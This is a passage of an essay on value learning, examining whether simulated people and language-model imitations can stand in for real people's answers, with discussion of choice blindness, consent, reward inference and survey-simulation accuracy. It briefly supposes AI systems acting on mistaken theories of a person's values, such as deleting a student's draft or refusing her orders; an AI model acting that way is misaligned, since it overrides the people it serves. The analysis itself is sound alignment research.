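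If true support is 55%, the original estimate was off by less than one and a half standard deviations, which is unremarkable. The new estimate is off by more than ten, so the company would treat the truth as practically impossible. This is especially bad for a system designed to ask people when it is unsure, because it would stop asking.

A simulator that also draws on other data may be worth some real answers, but rarely as many as it can generate. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of real people would answer a test question correctly, but 60% of simulated people do. With up to about six simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. From about 18 onwards, it excludes the true figure, and more answers only narrow it around the wrong one. Huang, Wu and Wang suggest using questions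 with known human answers to decide how many simulated answers to generate, and treating that number as how many people the model is worth.

*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that researchers who treat simulated answers as extra real ones lose any statistical guarantee unless the simulator matches reality perfectly. There are better ways to combine simulated and real answers, but they all require some real answers.

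### The checking problem

The third premise is too strong, because some errors can be detected from the simulation alone. If a simulated person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, or changes her answer when the options are reordered, something is probably wrong. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) recommends a similar test for simulated experiments when no comparable human results exist, in which researchers vary the treatment and check whether the answers change coherently.

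But coherent answers are not necessarily accurate. A simulated owner who always puts her time before the rug would pass every test of consistency and could still misrepresent the real owner. Realistic answers can even make errors harder to notice, because they give researchers confidence in the simulation.

The checking problem is the second of the three ways value learning can be circular. Once we have a real person's answer to a question, we no longer need the simulator for that question, so the simulator is useful only on questions nobody has checked. Trusting it there means assuming that the unchecked questions resemble the checked ones.

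Tan and Zrnic (2026) make this assumption precise in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*. They note that simulated data support no conclusions about real people unless something links the two. Their link is the assumption that the old questions and the new one are "exchangeable", meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. The errors on the old questions then indicate how large the error on the new one is likely to be.

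For example, suppose a simulator's average was within 12 points of the real average on nine out of ten earlier questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. If its average on a new question of the same sort is 60, the researcher should report a range of 48 to 72, plus an allowance for the limited number of samples. Tan and Zrnic tried a version of this on surveys of how warmly Americans feel towards various groups, using 33 tasks from an earlier survey wave. Intervals calculated as if the simulated answers were real were too narrow and badly biased, but the widened intervals contained the true values about as often as intended.

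A sample of real answers can therefore validate a simulator when the questions it will be asked are known in advance. Say a hospital lists the 10,000 questions its assistant might have to answer about patients' wishes, has patients answer 300 chosen at random, and finds that the simulator matches every answer. The hospital can then be about 95% confident that the simulator is wrong on fewer than 1% of the list. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for economic games, where researchers list every combination of players and payments, then test a random selection.

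Even a low error rate may not be good enough, because it matters where the errors fall. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but using them in a statistical analysis gave an estimate that was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A system that searches for the highest-rated action, like Hibbard's actor, would also tend to choose actions that the simulator overrates, even if those were only 1% of cases.

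Checking fails altogether when the new questions are unlike the old ones. One danger is that a language model may have memorised the test questions during training, so that it does better on them than on questions nobody has asked. Hullman and colleagues report that only one of 53 studies in a recent review tested language models on new scenarios. *Necessary for What?* (2026) sets out an audit for simulated survey respondents and warns that a model that passes it on questions already asked may still fail on new ones.

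Values also change. A simulator that matched a woman's answers perfectly last year may be wrong about how much risk she would accept now that she has a child. Someone would have to ask her again to find the error, because the simulator's past record covers only her old answers.

Tan and Zrnic show that their guarantee weakens gradually as the new questions become less like the old ones, but a researcher still has to judge how different they are. This judgement can depend on values. Switching off a lamp and switching off a ventilator look similar to a system that compares only the actions, and seeing why success on one is weak evidence of success on the other takes some knowledge of what people care about. Hullman and colleagues make the related point that if researchers could be confident that a model's errors would not distort their results, "they would no longer need to rely on LLM simulations".

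### Does the evidence have to be an answer?

The argument shows that value learning needs fresh evidence from real people, but not that those people have to answer questions. A system could instead watch what they buy, how they vote or where they walk.

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication, not just observation. He observes that children are agents with human-level intelligence, uncertain values and limited obedience, and that humans pass on values to them largely by talking. Simple signals can coordinate simple goals, but agents with complicated goals need language, because speakers can combine words to be as specific as the situation requires. He also traces misalignment to asymmetric information, where one party knows something that the other does not.

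An owner might walk around the rug because it is pale, or because a friend who has since died gave it to her. She takes the same route either way, but her reason would matter if the robot were deciding whether to replace the rug, once stained, with an identical new one. She could explain her reason in one sentence, and the robot might not learn it even from years of watching her.

LaCroix's evidence supports his weaker claim, that linguistic communication is highly valuable for aligning values, better than the stronger claim that no amount of observation could replace it. Even the stronger claim doesn't directly rule out simulated humans, since people can talk to a language model. But talking to the real owner is worthwhile because she knows things about herself that are in nobody's records, and a simulation built from those records lacks that information.

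### Text against interviews

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes that a system learn about patterns in the world from books and the internet, and learn which patterns are good from people's answers. Ideally, the text from books and the internet would have no moral content.

Defenders of simulated humans can reply that text is full of moral content. Laws, novels, obituaries and letters of complaint record what people praise and condemn, often with reasons. At 150 words a minute, an hour-long interview produces about 9,000 words, far fewer than a novel. Many authors have also thought about their subject for years, while someone answering a question may have thought about it for a few seconds.

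*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* supports this reply with several reasons to distrust direct answers. Such answers will probably reflect mainly quick judgements, with the usual biases. People may not know enough, as when a question about medical malpractice turns on details of both medicine and law. Some tasks, such as designing the best transit system, are too large for anyone to think through. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In one game the paper describes, a player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. Asking earlier players how much *should* be returned could reveal a community's norm, while asking how much usually is returned could miss it.

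Whether text or an interview is more informative depends on what the system does not yet know. If text has made a system 99% confident that a woman would refuse needless pain, her answer adds 0.08 bits on average. If text leaves the system with even odds on whether she wants coffee in bed, a truthful answer adds a full bit. Text is most informative about values that nearly everybody shares and least informative about what distinguishes one person from another, particularly someone who rarely writes anything down. A language model can guess at those differences, but researchers have to measure how accurate its guesses are. Text probably holds more information about human values than any interview, but an interviewer can ask about exactly what the text leaves out.

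### Choice blindness

Another objection to relying on real answers is that people may not know why they want what they want. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) trace this concern to a 1977 article by Nisbett and Wilson on how people report on their own mental processes. They complain that nobody had built a research programme on it, and offer their work on choice blindness as a remedy.

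Hibbard cites the original experiment, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. The researchers asked 120 people to pick the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs, then secretly handed them a photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Some had two seconds to decide, some had five and some had as long as they liked. Seventy of the participants were women, although the version Hibbard passes on describes the participants as men.

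The experimenter used a hidden second card to make the swap on three of the 15 pairs. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting what they said in interviews afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different.

Independent raters found that explanations of swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. Some participants mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features could not have been their reasons for choosing. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so some trace of the real choice remained.

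More recent evidence casts doubt on the idea that people fail to notice when their choices are swapped. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants picked out more, bringing the total to 92%. Ten people never objected during the experiment, but all later said they had noticed, and nine had assumed the wrong pictures were part of it. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention.

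This shows that when participants don't mention a swap, that is poor evidence that they missed it. It does not prove that the participants in 2005 were only being polite. Grassi and colleagues used more swaps and no sleight of hand, which both make swaps easier to notice, and people who have just learned about a trick may overestimate how much they saw.

Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they were shown. Under either explanation, a system that took those reasons at face value would have learned something untrue. If people notice the mistake but keep quiet, the system could improve their answers by making it easier to object, but if they don't notice it, better questions may not help. Replacing people with a simulator wouldn't help in either case, because it would copy the false reasons.

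### Preferences that the question creates

Sometimes a person may have no earlier preference to report. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people who receive the option they rejected can come to like it more within seconds. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, produced a change in the other direction. When an incorrect action led participants to an outcome they had wanted, they confidently rejected it, and this changed their later preferences.

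If a preference forms only when someone asks about it, no earlier data can contain it. The inequality assumes that the values exist first and then shape the data, and that assumption fails here. This is a reason to favour real people, since only asking the woman herself makes her preference one thing or the other.

A real person's answer also has less authority because a different wording might have produced a different preference. This is easier to test with a simulator, because a researcher can ask the same simulated person the question in 20 wordings and reset her memory each time. A real person would remember the first version. Answers that stay the same across all 20 wordings suggest a settled preference, and if they vary, the system learns that no single answer deserves much weight. This test works only if the simulator responds to wording as real people do, which researchers would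 still have to check.

The blog post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* takes the intermediate view that people have values but have to discover them. Its example is someone who eats escamoles for the first time and enjoys them. He then learns they are ant larvae and feels disgusted, but later decides the disgust is an automatic reaction to insects and gives it less weight. At each stage he has a belief about what he values, and new experience changes it.

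If this is right, a system that records what people say they want is recording guesses. A real person can improve her guess by tasting the dish, but a language model playing her has only other people's descriptions of how it tastes. An emulation might do better if it copied her responses to food and could receive a convincing imitation of the flavour.

### Predicted consent

So far, a person's answer has counted only as evidence, but it can also be a decision. When a patient agrees to an operation, she tells the surgeon what she prefers and also gives him permission to operate.

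Suppose a simulator predicts with 99% accuracy whether patients will agree to surgery. A surgeon who relies on it instead of asking a conscious patient operates without her consent, even if she would have said yes. Even 100% accuracy would not change this, just as a perfect election forecast would not put anybody in office. Giving the machine more information would weaken LaCroix's case for communication, which depends partly on gaps in that information, but it would not weaken the case for asking permission.

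A real person can also refuse both options, object to the question or change her mind next week. A simulated person can produce the same words, but her refusal can't stop an operator who wants a yes. If she says yes in only 10% of runs, the operator can run her 22 times and have a 90% chance of getting at least one yes.

Even if predictions of a person's answers have always been right so far, there is still reason to ask her, because no one can know that the next prediction will be right. Asking gives her a chance to catch a mistake before it affects her, and it may prompt her to think again and reach a decision she would not otherwise have made.

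Predictions of consent still have a proper use. Doctors have to guess what an unconscious patient would want, and nobody can ask people who have not been born. Predictions are also convenient for small everyday decisions. If a robot asked its owner for permission to move every cup, she would soon approve the requests without reading them, and her consent would mean very little.

She could instead agree once that the robot may act on its predictions about small matters but must ask her about large or irreversible ones. She would then have actually consented to the robot's use of predicted consent, but only as long as she can see what it does in her name and withdraw her permission. Hibbard's proposed contract between people and the system that models them would need to include the same right to withdraw.

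## Why even a perfect simulation would not show what a person values

Suppose somebody solved the checking problem and had a simulation that predicted exactly what a woman would do and say in any situation, including ones she will never face. An AI system with access to this simulation would still not have learned what she values.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in 2015 with what he called the "easy goal inference problem". He imagined giving a learner with unlimited computing power a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was wide open, even though any real learner will face a harder one.

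A system that only had to behave as the woman does could follow the table. But people want AI systems to do some things better than they can. To improve on her choices, a system has to decide which parts of her behaviour express what she wants and which are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's mistakes "the main affair". He accepts that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

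The system cannot recognise her mistakes unless it has already learned her values. This is the interpretation problem, the last of the three ways value learning can be circular.

### A smoker who says she wants to quit

Suppose the woman smokes 20 cigarettes a day and tells everyone she wants to quit. She sometimes throws away a full pack, then buys another the next morning. At least three accounts of what she values fit everything she does and says.

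| Reading | Why she smokes | Why she says she wants to quit | What an AI system would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling quitter | Craving defeats her plans | She means it | Help her quit, perhaps by refusing to order cigarettes |
| Contented smoker | She enjoys it and thinks it worth the cost | It spares her arguments with her family | Order the cigarettes and help her avoid the arguments |
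| Creature of habit | Habit | Habit, since people around her say such things | Neither, because she has no preference to serve |

More evidence would not rule out any of these readings. If she cries after lighting a cigarette, she may be a contented smoker upset by her family's disapproval, or a creature of habit who cries whenever she is tired. Anyone can keep a reading by assuming that she also values something else or makes another mistake.

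Researchers with a perfect simulation could run tests that nobody could run on the real woman. They might privately offer the simulated woman a pill that would permanently end her craving. If she took it, most people would conclude that she was struggling to quit. They would be assuming that one calm, private choice is better evidence of what she wants than the thousands of cigarettes she has smoked. This assumption is reasonable, but her behaviour doesn't establish it. Someone with different assumptions could say that she took the pill out of momentary guilt.

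### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward function

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the problem a mathematical form. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. If π is what she does in every situation, then

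π = p(R)

If the learner already knows what a person would do in every situation (her policy, π), watching her for longer would teach it nothing. It still has to work out from π both what she values (R) and how she turns those values into actions (p). Many pairs of p and R produce the same π, just as many pairs of numbers multiply to 12.

Behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function. For every reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the person's behaviour anyway. Mindermann and Armstrong call their proof of this trivial, and use it to construct three absurd explanations that fit a person's behaviour exactly.

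The smoker could be fully rational, with a reward function that gives 1 point to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. She would then light a cigarette after dinner because that is the only action worth a point. An AI system that accepted this explanation would help her keep doing what she already does.

She could also be fully anti-rational, always choosing the action she values least. Her reward function would then give −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. A system that acted on this explanation would try to stop her from doing anything she now does, including eating breakfast and visiting her friends.

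Her reward function could also be zero everywhere, with a planner that produces her behaviour regardless of reward. The system would then have no reason to prefer one outcome for her over another.

The standard choice model has the same ambiguity if β can be negative. The robot's owner valued the detour round the rug at 1, with β = 2, and took it 88% of the time. She would take it just as often if she valued it at −1 and β were −2, because she would then usually pick what she disliked.

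Some ambiguities in value learning are harmless. For example, multiplying all of someone's values by ten does not change which option she prefers. Others disappear if the learner watches a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this method doesn't work for someone whose rationality is unknown. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, it cannot rule out a reward function under which its choices are at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

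### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists also face endless theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this preference does not eliminate the three absurd explanations, although it seems that it should.

They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that explain the smoker's behaviour can also generate it, because a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. An explanation therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations are close to this minimum, because each consists of that program plus a short instruction, such as "give 1 point to whatever this program does".

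A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour probably has to specify both what she does and how far each action departs from what she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects someone's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each kind of purchase and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

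Even a small difference in length between explanations would matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's starting weight, a sensible explanation 20 bits longer than an absurd one starts at odds of about a million to one against. Observing the person's behaviour would never change these odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that part of this argument is a conjecture. They have good evidence that a sensible explanation is complicated, but the argument requires it to be more complicated than the alternatives. If people have goals and characteristic ways of pursuing them, the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour might already contain her goals and her weaknesses as separate parts. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they would be built from it. The length of a program also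 depends on the programming language, and the argument assumes a language that doesn't make one explanation artificially short.

None of this rules out reversed values. If we put a minus sign in front of both a sensible planner and its reward function, the new reward function is the opposite of the old one and the new planner pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, so the behaviour is the same. The reversed explanation is at most a few symbols longer. Both explanations make the same predictions, which in physics would make them equally useful. But an AI system would take the reward function out of the explanation and act on it, so a reversed sign would lead it to do the opposite of what the person wants.

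Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which define what counts as a person's value or mistake and cannot come from observation alone. They connect this to David Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

### Why asking her is not enough

Asking the smoker what she wants does not solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. A perfect simulation already includes everything she would say to any question, in any tone of voice, and whether she would blush. Her words mean something different under each of the three readings in the table, so more words do not show which reading is right. If the system asks "Do you really mean it?", the contented smoker says yes for the same reason as before.

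The real woman's friends cannot observe her values either, and they have to decide whether to believe her. Her own view of herself may not be reliable, since the choice blindness experiments suggest that people sometimes sincerely explain choices they did not make.

Researchers could look inside an emulation, which they cannot do with a table of her behaviour. They might find one process that forms plans to quit and another that makes her reach for a cigarette. This would be valuable evidence of a kind the theorem does not cover, since the theorem concerns only behaviour. But it would not show which process reflects what she values. Christiano suspects that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like "reproductive success", which nobody wants an AI system to pursue for them. He also thinks that cognitive science may eventually show that the question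 was not well defined.

On Sunday, however, the real woman could instruct her AI system to refuse any order for cigarettes during the next month. A simulation could predict this instruction, but as with consent to surgery, only she can give it. If she does, the system can act on her authority instead of on a theory about what she secretly wants.

The difficulty returns on Tuesday night, when she tells the system to forget what she said and order a pack. Someone has to decide which instruction counts. She can help by agreeing in advance to a rule, for example that she can cancel the ban only in the morning and after a day's delay. Letting her choose the rule is a normative assumption, but a modest one that she can understand and object to. She might also settle the question by thinking about it, since deciding to quit could give her a firm preference if she had none before.

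### Learning the errors together with the values

If assumptions about error are unavoidable, a system might still learn most of the details from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A system that wrongly assumed she was giving in to short-term pleasures might infer that she enjoys late nights of writing, then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

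Shah and colleagues used simulated people in a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly, and others had human-like faults. For example, one gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones, and another foresaw this temptation and took a longer, riskier route to avoid it. Each demonstrator also had a noisy version, which brought the total to 12.

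The system inferred rewards from 8,000 demonstrations, using a neural network to represent how the demonstrator planned. The researchers then scored the inferred rewards by how well someone would do by pursuing them perfectly, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| How the system modelled the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed the standard choice model | 79.7% |
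| Learned the planner from 7,000 cases with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

On average, the system did better when it learned the demonstrator's errors than when it assumed the wrong ones, and some wrong assumptions led to very low scores. The system scored only 8.5% when it assumed perfect planning but the demonstrator followed the standard choice model.

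Shah and colleagues also rearranged the walls and tested how well each version predicted the demonstrator's moves. For the perfect planner, the version with no starting assumption was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-perfect planning. Yet the best predictor had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. It also scored exactly 2.6% for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards it inferred barely depended on the demonstrator. We would expect this from the theorem, but it happened in only one experiment with one kind of network.

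Both successful versions relied on extra data or an extra assumption. One was given 7,000 cases in which somebody already knew what the demonstrator wanted. To use this version on the smoker, a developer would need many cases where her values were beyond dispute, and would have to assume that she plans the same way in those cases as when she wants a cigarette. The other was built on the assumption that people come close to getting what they want, so it would tend to classify her as a contented smoker.

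Shah and colleagues found that their neural network's approximate planning lowered its score more than learning the demonstrator's errors raised it. For the perfect demonstrator, an exact planning formula scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. They recommended a middle ground between learning everything and assuming a particular bias, but they had not tested any real people.

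*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) presents a more direct method, which trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. The model can then learn from behaviour that is flawed in any way, as long as the new demonstrations come from the same distribution as the training examples, with the same pattern of errors. Researchers no longer have to write down how people err, but the normative assumption is now in the labels, because somebody has to decide what the people in the training examples wanted.

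### When the model of error is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how much damage a small inaccuracy does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that it can do serious damage in some cases but is less harmful in others.

In the bad case, a person chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues could construct a person whose behaviour was as close as they liked to the system's model, but whose values the system would get badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They had to construct this person very artificially, by changing the probabilities only around the exact actions recorded.

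The reassuring case requires the person's choices to respond smoothly and consistently to her values. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, valuing chocolate more should never make her switch to vanilla. Under a strict version of this condition,

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The number c is larger when her choices distinguish more sharply between similar values. If c is 4 and the model's error is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.05, and halving the model's error halves this limit. The smoker might not satisfy the condition. If caring more about her health made her anxious, and anxiety made her smoke, she would behave as if she cared less.

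Hong and colleagues tested the prediction on grids. On some, the demonstrator had a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction but underestimated this risk. On others, the demonstrator was short-sighted. They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the system had to infer the pad's position from the steering. Ten people played a version of the game, and the researchers trained a model to imitate their recorded play and used it in place of human players. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The system's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as its model of the players became more accurate.

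These results are encouraging for engineers but do not solve the interpretation problem. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one true set of values, and say they are setting aside the possibility that several sets fit. They could recognise the crashes as mistakes because they knew where the landing pad was, but nobody has equivalent information about what the smoker values. They also warn that someone who relies on their formula when its condition does not hold could make a catastrophic error without noticing.

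Mistakes can even help a system learn what a person values, if it understands how she makes them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with two possible rewards beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference, but an over-optimistic person heads for the reward she prefers. Smoking might be similarly informative, but only if the system already knew precisely how craving affected the woman's choices.

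*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning how to get what they want. If the system knows only that a person learns well, meaning that her regret per decision shrinks towards zero over time, it can work out her favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the rest. If the smoker eventually settled on nicotine gum, the system could infer that gum suited her best, but not whether she would prefer patches or willpower if gum were unavailable. A stronger assumption, related to the standard choice model, gives guarantees about her full set of values that depend on how often she encounters each situation. The paper acknowledges that this model does not capture people's limited rationality, since they would need to know exactly how good each option was to follow it perfectly.

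The work from 2025 and 2026 therefore shows that a system can learn from worse behaviour than the early methods allowed, but only if somebody supplies either labelled examples or a stronger theory of how people choose.

### How far a few assumptions can go

Mindermann and Armstrong say that their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that a few normative assumptions, combined with enough data, would be sufficient. Hardly anyone would object to some of the necessary assumptions. One is that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite, which rules out the fully anti-rational smoker. Another is that people want something, which rules out the explanation in which every reward is zero.

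This is progress, because it rules out the explanations that would make an AI system behave most strangely. But it doesn't rule out either the struggling quitter or the contented smoker, since both are ordinary people. To choose between them, a system needs a more specific assumption, perhaps that people's considered plans matter more than their impulses. Many people would accept this for smoking but reject it for someone who plans to work every weekend and keeps giving in to the impulse to see her children.

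People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they may already share most of the assumptions a system needs. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* notes that people can recognise a goal even when someone fails to reach it, and can step in to help. The paper's system tries to do the same by modelling a person as someone who plans a little way ahead, acts, then plans again. It can then attribute a poor choice to limited planning instead of a desire to fail.

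Mindermann and Armstrong agree that people must share assumptions, since the theorem applies to humans as well as machines. A perfect simulation of the smoker's neighbours could therefore be more useful than one of the smoker, because the system could ask them what they think she wants. Their answers would reveal their assumptions, but someone would still have to decide whether those assumptions are worth following.

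The agreement is also weakest where a system would most need it. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Almost everyone would agree that a man who steps in front of a bus while reading his phone has made a mistake, but they would agree much less about the smoker.

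Another reply is that a person's values are related to one another. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) says he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from more basic values, such as health. Similarly, someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps will usually want the vaccine.

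De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things she values:

V(outcome) = intrinsic value + expected impact on other outcomes

Suppose a woman gives flu a value of −10 and staying well a value of 0. If she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 40% to 10%, her expected loss falls from 4 to 1, so the vaccine is worth 3 to her. A system that sees her get vaccinated can also learn something about how she values avoiding flu. De Font-Reaulx objects that an ordinary utility function loses this information, because it records how much she values the vaccine but not why.

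This structure could greatly reduce the number of questions a system must ask, and it can be used to predict how people would value outcomes that have never happened, such as new kinds of catastrophe. It is less helpful for finding the basic values from which the others follow. The smoker may value both her health and the relief of a cigarette. To learn how much weight she gives each, the system has to look at what she does and says, which again requires assumptions about her mistakes.

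De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of a smoker who falsely believes that smoking has a negligible effect on health and would not smoke otherwise. Suppose she gives the pleasure of smoking a value of 2 and serious illness a value of −100. If she thinks smoking raises her risk of illness from 10% to 11%, the expected loss is 1, so smoking is worth 1 to her overall. If it actually raises the risk to 30%, the expected loss is 20, and smoking is worth −18 by her own standards. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should serve the preference she has or the one she would have if she knew the truth. Proposals to let a simulated person reflect with better information are based on the informed preference, but a perfect record of her behaviour would be the same whichever answer is right.

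## How closely language models reproduce what people say they value

The imitation models that researchers can question today are mostly language models, and unlike the imagined perfect simulation of the smoker, they reproduce only part of what people say. Their accuracy matters even though the interpretation problem is unsolved, because a system that mispredicts a person's answers has worse evidence to interpret.

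### Interviews with 1,052 people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer asked each participant for their life story and their views on issues such as policing. The interviews lasted about two hours, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To question a simulated participant, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o that person's whole transcript and told it to imitate them.

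The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about subjects such as religion, gender roles and public policy. The simulated participants matched about 69% of their real counterparts' answers. Random guessing would match about 27%, since the questions had 3.7 possible answers on average.

That looks mediocre until one considers how often people match themselves. When the participants answered the same questions two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their answers. Park and colleagues therefore report normalised accuracy:

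normalised accuracy = simulation's agreement with the person / person's agreement with herself

If a simulation matches 68% of a woman's answers and she repeats 80% of them, its normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80, or 85%. The study's headline result was also 85%, the average across participants.

Dividing by a person's agreement with herself makes sense because no simulation can predict answers that she gives partly at random. But a simulation can match her answers more often than she does herself. Suppose she says yes to a question 80% of the time. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a simulation that always says yes will match her 80% of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be 80/68, or 118%.

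A bigger problem is that the 85% figure doesn't measure how well the simulation captures the individual, because many survey questions have one very popular answer. In a 2026 revision of the study, Park and colleagues switched to Claude Opus 5.5 and compared the simulations with giving everyone the most common answer. The last column below divides each figure by 79.5%, the rate at which participants agreed with their own answers.

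| Source of the predicted answers | Agreement with participants | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A method that uses no information about the individual therefore scores 75%. Adding the interview closes half of the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency, and adding both the interview and the survey closes two thirds. This substantial gain comes from information about the person. Some of it is easy to achieve, though, because participants stated the answer to about one question in ten during the interview, and gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten.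 For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but made the revisions afterwards.

The participants also played five games for real money. These come closer to testing values than most survey questions do, because players have to weigh their own earnings against fairness or cooperation. The two-hour interviews about participants' lives helped the model predict their opinions, but not their choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given the interview missed those choices by an average of 0.28, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

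### The average, the spread and one person's answer

Headline accuracy figures often mix three targets: the average answer in a population, the spread of answers within it, and the answer of one particular person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that a simulation can easily match the first two without matching the third. If a researcher shuffles the simulated answers to a question among the simulated people, the average and the spread stay the same, but the predictions are assigned to the wrong people.

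Ahn and his co-authors reviewed 52 papers that used simulated answers. In 35 of them, researchers checked only averages. Eleven papers also tested the spread of answers, and only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of those six reported how accurate it would have been to predict the average for everyone.

Comparing a simulation with the average answer matters because predicting the average for everyone can score well. Suppose people rate the importance of dying at home from 0 to 100, with an average of 70, and one woman would say 90. A simulation that predicts 70 for everyone is 20 points off for her, so it scores 80%, but it captures nothing that distinguishes her from anyone else.

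Digital twins are simulated people built from detailed records of real individuals, and their makers hope to capture these differences. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Of the same people, 1,784 then took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

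| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random guesses | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close each prediction is to the person's answer, and the hundreds of extra answers barely improved it. The correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins who give higher answers, improved more but stayed weak. If both sets of answers followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 would let someone guess correctly from their twins' answers which of two people gave the higher answer 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

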